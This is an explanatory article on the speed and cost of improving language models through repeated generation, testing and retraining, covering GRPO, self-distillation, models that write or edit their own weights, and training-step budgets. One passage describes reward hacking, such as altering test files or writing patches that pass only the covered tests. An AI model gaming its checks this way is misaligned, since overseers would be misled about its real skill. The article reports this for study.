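# How fast language models can improve through repeated cycles of generation, experiment and retraining

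## The loop, its stages and what counts as useful speed

A large language model is a program that responds to text by producing more text, including computer code. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Developers can improve a model by running it in a loop. The model makes many attempts at a task, a test shows which ones worked, and a training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The adjusted model then makes the next batch of attempts. How fast a model improves this way depends on how long each round takes, how much the model improves in each round, and whether those gains last through later rounds.

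Researchers often call this self-improvement. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for loops that run without continuous human correction and in which each round builds on the results of earlier ones. Other programs may still do the grading. By that standard, a loop in which engineers choose the tasks and approve every release is only partly self-improvement, but its speed is calculated the same way.

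### From training to a fixed release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, divides the making of a model into stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model an immense amount of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then prepares the base model for use, partly through further training on selected examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Deployment then puts the finished system into use. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained a recent coding model in the same order,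 first continuing the pretraining and then applying large-scale reinforcement learning.

A model's weights normally stay the same after deployment. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, says that Anthropic does not update the weights behind an existing model name and releases a changed model under a new name. Behaviour can still shift slightly because the software around the weights does change.

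*Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives two reasons for freezing a model's weights. Training on new material tends to overwrite what the weights held before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. And if every piece of user feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, add a practical reason that may matter just as much. Benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests all refer to one exact released checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, so if the file changes, someone has to redo that work. Liu and colleagues consider this a greater burden than the computing. They have some interest in saying so, since their own method leaves the released file recoverable, but the burden is real regardless of the method's merits.

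### Learning in the context and learning in the weights

A model's performance can improve while its weights stay fixed. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write the model's behaviour as π<sub>θ</sub>(· | c), the probabilities of its possible outputs given weights θ and context c. Experience can change this behaviour through either θ or c. Adding a corrected example to the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once, may improve the very next answer without any training, but the improvement is lost when the example is removed.

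Most of what users experience as an assistant's memory works through the context, without changing the model's weights. Transformer explains that Claude's memory of a user is chat information in a separate database that the model can consult like a file attachment.

Text in the context is available at once and leaves the weights unchanged, but old and new experience compete for limited room, and the model must process the extra text every time. A lesson in the weights takes up no room in the context, but putting it there is expensive, and an update that helps with one task can hurt another. Mistakes in the weights are also harder to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a database, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from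 the weights. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would remove the pattern, along with everything else the model has learned since. Researchers disagree about whether deployed assistants need weight changes at all, but the loop described here does change the weights.

### One bug report through six stages

A cycle is one pass through the loop and has six stages: generate, test, score, update, check and deploy. In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to fix bugs in real software. Their set-up shows the first four stages clearly.

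The model receives a bug report and a copy of the software that contains the bug. Its only tool is a command line, which it uses to read, search and edit files and to run tests, for up to 100 turns. One complete attempt, including the tool calls, is called a rollout. The model generates eight rollouts for each bug, each in an isolated copy of the software so that edits from one don't corrupt the results of another.

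When a rollout ends, a program tests the edited code against a suite of tests that the model has not seen. The score, or reward, is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Whatever decides whether a rollout succeeded is called the verifier. Testing and scoring are nearly the same step here, because the score depends only on whether the tests pass. They are separate steps when the result needs judgement. For example, Luo and colleagues also trained the model on research questions, where a second language model had to compare each answer with a reference answer.

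Suppose three of the eight rollouts fix the bug. The training program compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the weights to make the choices in those three more likely and the choices in the other five less likely.

The new weights may be worse in some way that the reward did not measure, so a check comes before deployment. Cursor runs each new checkpoint of its coding model, Composer, against suites of evaluation tasks and deploys it only after finding no significant regressions (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). The next bug report then goes to the new version. In a training run that no customer uses, deployment only means that the trainer passes the new weights to the program that generates rollouts (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026, *RL Systems Mind the Gap*), and the thorough check can wait.

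Over 60 updates, the success rate in the bug-fixing experiment rose from about 11 percent to about 43 percent, with a peak near 60. The average response grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens (word fragments) as the model investigated more before editing.

All of this relies on the reward measuring the right thing. Reward hacking is earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) attributes it to weaknesses in the evaluation process, which the model exploits. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a model rewarded for simple code might split its code into artificially small functions to score well on the metric. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, as when a patch handles only the inputs that the tests cover. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment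 has a loophole; for example, a rollout could alter the test files. The first generally calls for a better reward and the second for a more secure environment. Either kind makes measurements of speed unreliable, because the score rises quickly while skill does not.

### The arithmetic of speed

Call the six stage times t<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>6</sub>. The cycle time is the time from producing a rollout to using weights that have learned from it. If the stages run one after another, then

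cycle time = t<sub>1</sub> + t<sub>2</sub> + … + t<sub>6</sub>

and the next cycle starts when this one ends. If the stages run in parallel, each working on a different batch, then

time between updates = the largest of t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>6</sub>

but every batch must still pass through all six stages, so the cycle time is no shorter than before.

In a hypothetical loop, generating takes 6 minutes, testing 3, scoring 1, updating 4, checking 4 and deploying 2. If the stages run in sequence, a cycle takes 20 minutes, which allows 72 updates a day. If they run in parallel, a new version appears every 6 minutes, or 240 times a day. But a rollout that begins at noon still doesn't affect the model in use until 12:20, and about three other versions go live in the meantime. Halving the testing time would shorten this delay by a minute and a half but leave the number of updates unchanged. A second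 set of machines for generating would reduce the interval between versions to 4 minutes, the time that updating and checking each take, but wouldn't shorten the delay.

Real systems behave much like this. Chen and colleagues describe the rollouts as a queue that the generator fills and the trainer empties. In one of their runs, the trainer spent 74 percent of its time waiting, so a faster trainer would not have sped up the run. Generation is usually the bottleneck. *DORA* (2026), which presents a training system built around this problem, reports that generation takes 50 to 80 percent of a step. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, a training step took 1,164 seconds when generation and updating took turns on shared chips, and 572 seconds when they ran at the same time on separate chips.

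When generation and training overlap, some rollouts come from an older version of the model. A rollout's staleness is the number of times the weights have been updated since the model produced it, and rollouts from the current version are called on-policy. Training on very stale rollouts makes learning worse, so developers set a limit and discard rollouts that exceed it. Luo and colleagues allowed a staleness of at most one update. Prime Intellect, a company that publishes training software, reports that single rollouts on long coding tasks can last up to a few hours, and its software keeps updating the weights while they run. A model can therefore change every few minutes, yet hours can pass before it learns from a particular attempt.

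Improvement per day is the gain per cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per day, provided the gain per cycle stays roughly steady. In the bug-fixing experiment, the model gained 32 percentage points over 60 steps, or about half a point per step. At 1,164 seconds per step, it would complete 74 steps and gain about 40 points in a day. At 572 seconds per step, it would gain about 80 points, raising its success rate from 11 percent to above 90. That estimate is doubtful because the measured success rate peaked near 60 percent and then fell. Cycle times also change during training. Luo and colleagues timed only the first five steps, and the responses more than doubled in length over the training run.

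Compute is counted the same way, as the total used across all stages, including failed and discarded rollouts, divided by the gain. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one graphics processor used for one hour. The timing tests ran on three processors, so a step used about 0.97 GPU-hours when the stages ran in turn and 0.48 when they overlapped. If all 60 steps had run at those speeds, each percentage point of gain would have taken roughly 1.8 GPU-hours without overlap or 0.9 with it, not counting the ordinary computers that ran the tests. Overlap saves money by leaving fewer expensive chips idle, although the work in each cycle stays the same.

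### Three loops on different clocks

People use "cycle" for loops of very different lengths, so they can easily quote the pace of one as if it applied to another.

A training step within a single run takes minutes, or much longer when the tests are slow. *LoongSage* (2026), which describes another training system, reports an average of 581 seconds per step with shared chips and 429 with overlapping stages. The tasks in *Frontis-MA1* (2026) are machine-learning engineering jobs that must run before they can be scored, and a step averaged 97 minutes with the stages in sequence and 51 with overlap. The weights a step produces are usually used only in the next step.

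An update to a product in use takes hours at the fastest, and Cursor's five-hour releases are the standard example. Each update has to pass a check and reach users. Most products are updated far less often, and their weights may not change at all between releases. A new model generation takes months because it can include pretraining as well as all the later stages. The loops are nested, with many training steps inside each generation, so doubling the speed of those steps does not double how often new generations arrive.

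### Two tests of useful speed

A fast loop is useful only if it passes two tests. First, the model must learn before the task or the world has moved on, which depends on the delay rather than the number of updates per day. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), for example, describes experiments that train a model on facts that changed between roughly monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. If a loop took six weeks to learn each snapshot, a newer one would always be out before it finished, however many training steps it ran per hour. A programmer who has just corrected an assistant's mistake may need the model to learn the correction by the end of the afternoon.

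The second test is whether retraining achieves the gain with fewer resources than another method would. A longer prompt is the obvious alternative, and a strong one. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, streams of related tasks from four environments, 109 tasks in all, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. With no learning, it succeeded 28.8 percent of the time. The better of two methods of updating the weights raised this to 37.0 percent. Keeping past attempts in the prompt, with the weights frozen, raised it to 49.4 percent, and the best combination of the two approaches reached 51.6 percent. Retraining therefore added about two points once past attempts were in the prompt, and it helped in only 13 or 14 of 20 paired comparisons. It also restored some of the checks on its own work that the model often skipped when past attempts were in the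 prompt.

Rewriting the prompt works less well when the tasks change. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a similar-sized model worked through three unrelated fields in turn, starting with software tool use, then finance, then biology. Rewriting the prompt improved the finance score by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. A method that updates the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version finished at or above its starting score in all three fields. In the first experiment, the tasks shared an environment, so old attempts remained useful for new ones. Neither experiment establishes what much larger models would do.

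When a prompt and an update give the same gain, the choice between them depends on how often people use the model. If an update costs U and the longer prompt adds p to the cost of each request, the update pays for itself after U/p requests, provided they arrive before the lesson goes out of date. For example, a $500 update that saves one cent per request pays for itself after 50,000 requests. A popular product would reach that number quickly, but a model used only on one team's codebase might never reach it.

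The other alternative to retraining is to wait for the next general model. If that model will bring the same improvement, retraining only brings it sooner. For example, a five-week effort to match a model due in six weeks gains one week.

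## How results are turned into new weights

After the verifier scores a batch of rollouts, the update stage uses the scores, and sometimes error messages or written critiques, to make small changes to the weights. The update method determines how much the model improves per cycle and whether it learns from failed attempts.

Nearly every method relies on a gradient. For each weight, the training program calculates how fast a chosen quantity would rise if that weight increased slightly. The gradient, written ∇<sub>θ</sub>, is the list of these rates, and an update changes each weight by a small amount proportional to its rate. The methods differ mostly in which quantity they are meant to raise.

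### Fine-tuning on the model's own successes

The simplest approach is to keep the rollouts that passed, discard the rest, and train the model to reproduce what is left. If the model wrote the tokens y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>, … in response to task x, the quantity to raise is

log π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) = Σ<sub>t</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>)

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write that same rollout again.

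For reasoning in language models, the method goes back to *STaR* (2022) by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues. They had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on it. Questions the model always got wrong would have contributed nothing, so for those they put the answer in the prompt as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on the result as though the model had written it without the hint.

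A correct answer is not always a good training example. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on each of two sets of 800 correct answers. The model had written one set unaided and the other when given a full solution. It originally scored 54.8 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its score was roughly unchanged, at 51.0 percent, after training on the unaided answers, but fell to 20.2 percent after training on the guided ones.

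The guided answers were about 2,000 tokens long, against 12,000 for the unaided ones, and contained very little doubt or backtracking. The model learned to write as if it had already seen the solution, which it hasn't when it takes the test. Hints of the kind used in *STaR* could cause the same problem, though a bare answer gives away much less than a full solution. When Kim and colleagues cut the reasoning out of the hint and left only the short final write-up, the model's answers stayed nearly as long and as hesitant as its unaided ones.

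### Policy gradients

Fine-tuning on successes ignores the failures, which are often most of the batch. Policy gradients can use both. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, here the model's probabilities π<sub>θ</sub>. The quantity to raise is the expected reward, meaning the reward R of every possible rollout multiplied by its probability and added up:

J(θ) = Σ<sub>y</sub> π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) R(x, y)

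Changing the weights changes only the probabilities. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient is

∇<sub>θ</sub>J = E[ R(x, y) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) ]

where E is the average over rollouts that the model itself produces. A training program can estimate this average from a batch. It needs only the reward for each rollout and no knowledge of how the verifier arrived at it, so the verifier can be a test suite, a simulator or a person.

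If R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the failed rollouts add nothing to the sum, which leaves only fine-tuning on the successes. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for ReST-EM, a later version of filtered fine-tuning.

To make failures count, the program subtracts a baseline b from each reward. This leaves the expected gradient the same, because the probabilities of all possible rollouts always add up to 1, and so the average of ∇log π is zero. But a rollout that scores below the baseline now has a negative weight, and the update makes it less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same task. The model makes a group of K attempts, and attempt i gets the advantage

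A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − r̄) / std(r)

where r̄ is the group's average reward and std(r) its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Take the bug report from the previous section, with three successes in eight rollouts. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each success is 0.625 above it and each failure 0.375 below. The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484, so each success gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. The three positive numbers and the five negative ones cancel exactly.

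| Successes in 8 | Success, before division | Failure, before division | Success, after division | Failure, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +0.625 | −0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

When all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average. Every advantage is then zero, so the weights don't change and the computing used for the rollouts is wasted. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

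This is common. The bug-fixing model initially succeeded about 11 percent of the time. If it had exactly that chance on every bug, 39 percent of the groups (0.89<sup>8</sup>) would contain no success. Real bugs vary in difficulty, which raises the wasted share. For a task that the model solves one time in a hundred, 92 percent of groups are wasted.

Dividing by the spread is optional. It gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all attempts have the same result, like the one with a single success. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) omits it from its version of GRPO to avoid that bias.

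GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. A program often takes several update steps from the same batch, so after the first step the rollouts come from slightly older weights than the ones being updated. GRPO therefore multiplies each token's advantage by the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. It clips this ratio at 1 ± ε. With ε at 0.2, a token in a successful rollout stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20 percent.

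The method is weakest at assigning credit. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so in the bug-fixing experiment a single number applied to tens of thousands of tokens. If a rollout fixes the bug after twenty pointless commands, training makes those commands more likely too. This should average out over many rollouts, since pointless commands also appear in failures, but generating rollouts takes most of the time in a cycle.

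### Self-distillation

A failed program usually produces more information than a score of zero, such as an error message that names the faulty line or a test result that shows the expected output. Self-distillation lets a model learn from that text. In ordinary distillation, a weaker model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger model gives to each next token. In self-distillation, the stronger model is the same model with extra information in its context.

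Hübotter and colleagues call their version SDPO. The model first answers question x without help, and the environment returns feedback f. The same model then processes the question, the feedback and its finished answer together, and assigns new probabilities to each token of that answer. It writes nothing new at this point, so the extra step is cheap compared with generating a rollout. Training then reduces

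L(θ) = Σ<sub>t</sub> KL( π<sub>θ</sub>(· | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) ‖ π<sub>θ</sub>(· | x, f, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The program treats the probabilities from the model with the feedback as fixed, so training moves the model without the feedback towards them.

In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes Python code that sets the end of the range to n + 1, so n is included. The feedback is that n should be left out. With this feedback in its context, the model gives a lower probability to the few tokens that set the end of the range and about the same probability to most of the others. Suppose the probability of the "+" falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Its advantage is then log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, while a token whose probability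 stays the same has an advantage of zero. GRPO would have given every token in the function the same penalty.

When the environment returns only a pass or a fail, SDPO can add a successful attempt from the same group to the context of the failed ones. When every attempt fails but each returns an error message, SDPO can still learn, while GRPO cannot. On 131 programming-contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B from 27.9 to 48.8 percent. GRPO reached 41.2 percent, which SDPO matched with a quarter of the rollouts. SDPO's advantage depended on the model's ability to use feedback. It grew with model size, and on a 1.5-billion-parameter model SDPO did worse than GRPO.

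Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, put an expert's demonstration in the teacher's context instead of an error message, and trained one model on three skills in turn without the earlier ones getting worse. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model write a corrected second attempt after receiving feedback, then trains it to make its first attempt more like the second. For agents that act over many steps, *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) adds training on predicting the environment's response. This made the feedback more useful to the teacher, but training on prediction alone left the model worse at its tasks than before.

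The reward never appears in the formula, so Shenfeld and colleagues rely on an assumption to explain why this training should raise it. Reinforcement learning that rewards success but penalises straying from the current model has a known best solution, π\*, proportional to π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) exp(R/β), where β sets the size of the penalty. They assume that the teacher, which is the model with a demonstration in its context, behaves approximately like π\*. In their tool-use test, the model solved 42 percent of examples alone and 100 percent with demonstrations, while staying closer to the original model than a conventionally fine-tuned one did. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, prove that if the teacher were π\*, self-distillation and the policy gradient would point in exactly the same direction. When they measured the updates on Qwen3 models,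 those from self-distillation were less aligned than GRPO's with the direction that would raise rewards on new problems, and often pointed away from it.

Adhinarta and colleagues' re-test of SDPO is more damaging. The original coding experiment trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only some of the test cases. They split the problems into training and test sets and ran 200 steps on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. On the unseen problems, GRPO gained 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO lost 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9. SDPO learned faster at first on the training problems, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps on the two Qwen3 models. Results on science questions were similar. After training on chemistry, a model scored 77.7 percent in that subject with SDPO and 68.9 with GRPO, but its average in the other four subjects fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 with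 GRPO.

Kim and colleagues give the same explanation as for the guided answers above. A teacher that has seen the solution has no need to write "wait" or "perhaps". They counted about 182 such words per answer without the solution and 9 when the model had the full solution in its context. Training towards that teacher removes the habit of doubting and checking, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40 percent. Hübotter and colleagues had also noticed that answers became shorter, but interpreted this as efficiency. In one chemistry example, the GRPO-trained model spent 5,549 tokens on circular reasoning and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO-trained model answered correctly in 764. Both readings can be right, because hesitation is mostly waste on a narrow set of similar questions but helps the model catch its mistakes on unfamiliar and harder problems.

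Self-distillation does produce fast early gains, but on current evidence they are limited to tasks that closely resemble the training tasks. All of these models are small, and SDPO's results improved with model size, so the re-tests don't show what would happen with a much larger model.

### Models that write their own training data

In the methods so far, people design the update and the model supplies the attempts. In SEAL, a system by Zweiger and colleagues, the model also writes the training material. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of its implications. A program fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the passage. In the outer loop, the training program rewards the self-edits that led to the best answers, so that the model becomes better at writing material it can learn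 from. The fine-tuning changes only an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed.

On passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the model answered 47.0 percent of questions correctly without the passage in its prompt after training on self-edits, against 33.5 percent after fine-tuning on the passage itself. Training on self-edits also gave higher accuracy than training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model chose how to train itself on a few examples of each visual puzzle, including which rotations and reflections to add to the data and settings such as the learning rate. After reinforcement learning, 72.5 percent of its choices led to a solution, against 20 percent before. The second experiment provides little evidence, because it had only 40 trials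 (five self-edits for each of eight test puzzles) and used puzzles that the researchers knew the model could solve with the right settings.

Rewards in SEAL are slow to compute, because scoring one self-edit requires fine-tuning a model and then testing it. Zweiger and colleagues put this at roughly 30 to 45 seconds, so eight self-edits for a single passage would take four to six minutes if run one after another. The rewards also go out of date quickly, because a self-edit that helps the current weights may do nothing once the model has learned the same material. GRPO was unstable in this setting, so the researchers used ReST-EM instead. The outer loop also needs questions with known answers for each training passage, and most new documents don't come with any.

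SEAL's designers still decided what form a self-edit should take. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) relaxes this constraint by having the model write its own templates. It also points out that the test measures how well the model knows the one passage a self-edit put into its weights, not whether the model has become better at absorbing the next one, which a loop that speeds itself up would need.

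### Training on a single problem

A model can also train on one problem while trying to solve it, which is called test-time training. The new weights are usually used only for that problem. The method suits problems that are hard enough to justify the extra computation and whose answers a program can check.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on contest problems where the model had less than a 3 percent chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. Fewer than one attempt in 2,000 succeeds at that rate, so GRPO would get group after group of zero rewards and do no better than guessing repeatedly with the original model. SDPO used the error message from each failure to update the weights. It reached the same chance of a solution with a third as many attempts as either independent guessing or a conversation that kept the earlier attempts in the context. This comparison doesn't include the compute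 used for the updates.

Other problems have graded scores, such as a program's running time, instead of a pass or a fail. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) built TTT-Discover for these. It keeps training an open-weight model on one problem and favours the best attempts over a good average, because only the best solution matters. They put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. That is worth spending to speed up a program that runs on thousands of machines, but it is far too expensive for a routine question, because the whole cost of the update goes towards one answer.

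The objection that self-distillation overfits its training problems matters little here, because the training problem is the only one that needs solving. However, little improvement accumulates across problems, because the operator either discards the new weights and starts the next problem from the same model, or keeps them and risks overfitting to the earlier problem.

### Weight edits without gradients

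In November 2026, two groups reported changing a model's weights without computing a gradient. In the first case, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT had a frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, edit the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. They gave Astra a programming environment in which it could read and overwrite the small model's weights. Qwen was known to fall into loops on mathematics problems, repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra traced the loops to a pattern in two layers and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, about 0.016 percent of the total. The score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 7.9 percent to 48.1 percent, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93 percent to 33.1 percent, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. The Russian business magazine Инк reported that the successful session took about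 20.3 hours.

In a control experiment, Astra edited Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely looped, and the score rose only from 6.8 to 7.7 percent. The first model gained more because the edit removed an obstacle to abilities it already had, and Gemma 3 270M had no such obstacle. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, cautioned in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra can probably make such edits only because its training data included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

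Takehi and colleagues named a model that edits its own weights as a next step, and within weeks Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights and its graded answers to 256 practice problems, and let it run itself up to 20 times. The model could write code to change any of its weights except in a few excluded parts, such as the output layer, but the environment blocked gradients and training. It could then answer the same problems with and without an edit and compare the scores. Before the model submitted an edit, a program tested the edit on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use, and the model then decided whether to submit it.

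Each session lasted up to three hours, and the ones behind the largest gains ran on a single GPU. The model withdrew from five of the first eight sessions. In three of those it found no edit worth keeping, and in the other two its edit showed almost no benefit in the final check. It submitted edits in the remaining three sessions, which changed accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points. The 0.5-point change is too small to distinguish from chance. The best edit simply added 0.5 to one kind of setting in all 48 layers of a certain type, which, by the model's account, makes those layers forget faster.

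Each of the eight sessions in Fan and colleagues' experiment began from the base weights, and the sessions differed only in their random seed. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the edits did not build on one another. Accuracy rose over the sessions because the three submitted edits happened to come in ascending order, which would occur by chance one time in six. In the reverse order, the same edits would have made the model worse twice. Fan and colleagues' description of the model as getting better and better, with accuracy that only rises, is therefore misleading.

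The 6.6-point gain is solid, but it came almost entirely from the model finishing more of its answers. The share of answers that ran out of tokens, which count as wrong, fell from 33.6 percent to 26.1, while accuracy rose from 57.2 percent to 63.8. Among finished answers, about 86 percent were correct both before and after the edit. If that rate had stayed exactly the same, the extra finished answers alone would have added about 6.5 of the 6.6 points. The rate was also about 86 percent with the second-best edit. There is little sign that the model became better at mathematics. Only about 6 percent of the original model's answers were stuck in loops, so most of the unfinished ones were just long, and a higher token limit would probably have made some of them correct, but with more compute per answer.

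Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and about nine in ten of its attempts to run code produced errors. The 4-billion version's edits broke it in every test, and it eventually withdrew them. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That may well be true, but each smaller model had only one full session on its own weights, and the 27-billion version also withdrew its changes in its first session.

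In what may be the most impressive result, the 27-billion-parameter model repaired a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues had overwritten eight rows of one matrix in the copy with noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values. The copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the original, and would have reached 55.0 percent if the model had not also altered 19 healthy matrices. As with the loops, the model had a specific fault to find. The researchers have not tested whether such edits can add up, because they have not yet had an edited model run the next session on itself.

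## The time and cost of one training step

A training step involves more than calculating an update from scored rollouts. When the tests are automatic, no stage waits for a person, so the speed of the loop depends only on computers and developers can time it to the second.

### Three programs and the traffic between them

Chen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis describe a training system as three connected programs. The generator runs copies of the model that write rollouts. The environment carries out the model's commands in a sandbox (an isolated computer) and returns a reward. The trainer calculates an update from the rollouts and rewards, usually with a variant of GRPO, and sends the new weights to the generator.

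The generator and the trainer usually run on separate chips because they have different bottlenecks. The generator writes one token at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory for each one, so it is limited by memory speed. The trainer processes whole rollouts at once and is limited by arithmetic speed. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues, 2026) adds that giving more chips to a single copy of the generating model soon stops helping, which is why large systems run many copies side by side.

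Environments run mostly on ordinary processors, but a system needs many of these processors because every rollout needs its own sandbox. For Composer 2, Cursor made each sandbox a small virtual machine with a full set of programming tools. One of its clusters can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 a second. When Chen and colleagues tried 960 rollouts at once, some sandboxes failed and others took an hour to start. The cause was a limit on their account with Modal, which supplied the sandboxes. After Modal raised the limit, they could run high numbers of rollouts at once.

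### One step, worked through

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues published measurements from a run that trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion weights, on software engineering tasks. They used 256 Nvidia H200 chips, 64 for the trainer and 192 for the generator. Each step used 512 rollouts (16 attempts at each of 32 problems) of up to 32,000 tokens each.

The generator delivered 1.95 usable rollouts a second, and the trainer could process 2.75. Since the two ran at the same time, the generator set the pace:

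time per step = 512 / 1.95 ≈ 263 seconds

steps per day = 86,400 / 263 ≈ 330

chip time per step = 256 × 263 / 3,600 ≈ 19 GPU-hours

The trainer needed only 186 of those 263 seconds, so it should have been idle 29 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues measured an idle time of 30 percent.

*How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026), a price comparison by the chip-rental company Hyperbolic, listed July rates from $3.49 to $6.87 per GPU-hour. At those rates, a step costs about $65 to $128, a day of training costs $21,000 to $42,000, and each rollout that reaches the trainer costs 13 to 25 cents. These figures exclude the cost of the computers that run the sandboxes.

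These figures could be too high, because customers often pay less than the advertised price. For the older H100 chip, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate in mid-October at $3.53 an hour, about 29 percent above the $2.74 transaction rate. But July's prices may already be too low, because H200 rents had gone up 160 percent since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

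A training step can also make the model worse. After the first step of this run, the number of problems the model failed on all 16 attempts rose sharply, and the average reward recovered only slowly. Chen and colleagues think the tasks were slightly too hard and that early training made the model worse at problems it could previously solve.

The generator also started more rollouts than the trainer needed, stopped once it had enough, and discarded the rest, which came to 60 percent of those it started. It therefore had to start about 1,280 rollouts to get 512 usable ones. Discarding the extra rollouts keeps a few slow ones from holding up the whole step, but the discarded rollouts have already used chip time. It presumably also removes long attempts more often than short ones, in which case the model gets less practice on the problems that need the most work.

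### Easy tasks and slow rollouts

In a second run, Chen and colleagues trained the open-weight model GLM-5 with 128 H200s for the trainer and 128 for the generator. This time the tasks were too easy. On average, the model succeeded in all 16 attempts on 55 percent of the problems, and it learned nothing from those problems. At that rate, the generator would have to attempt about 71 problems to find 32 useful ones. The rollouts also grew longer during training, from 20 tool calls to 51.

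That is why the trainer spent 74 percent of its time waiting in this run, the equivalent of leaving 95 of the 256 chips idle. In the Qwen run, the trainer spent 30 percent of its time waiting, which was equivalent to only 19 idle chips because the trainer was a much smaller part of the system.

Choosing better tasks would have helped more than faster chips. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Poolside, a coding-model company, first tested its starting model on the training tasks. Poolside dropped the tasks that the model always or never solved, and chose most often from the hardest of the rest. But this selection goes out of date as the model improves, so the tasks have to get harder during the run to keep each step useful.

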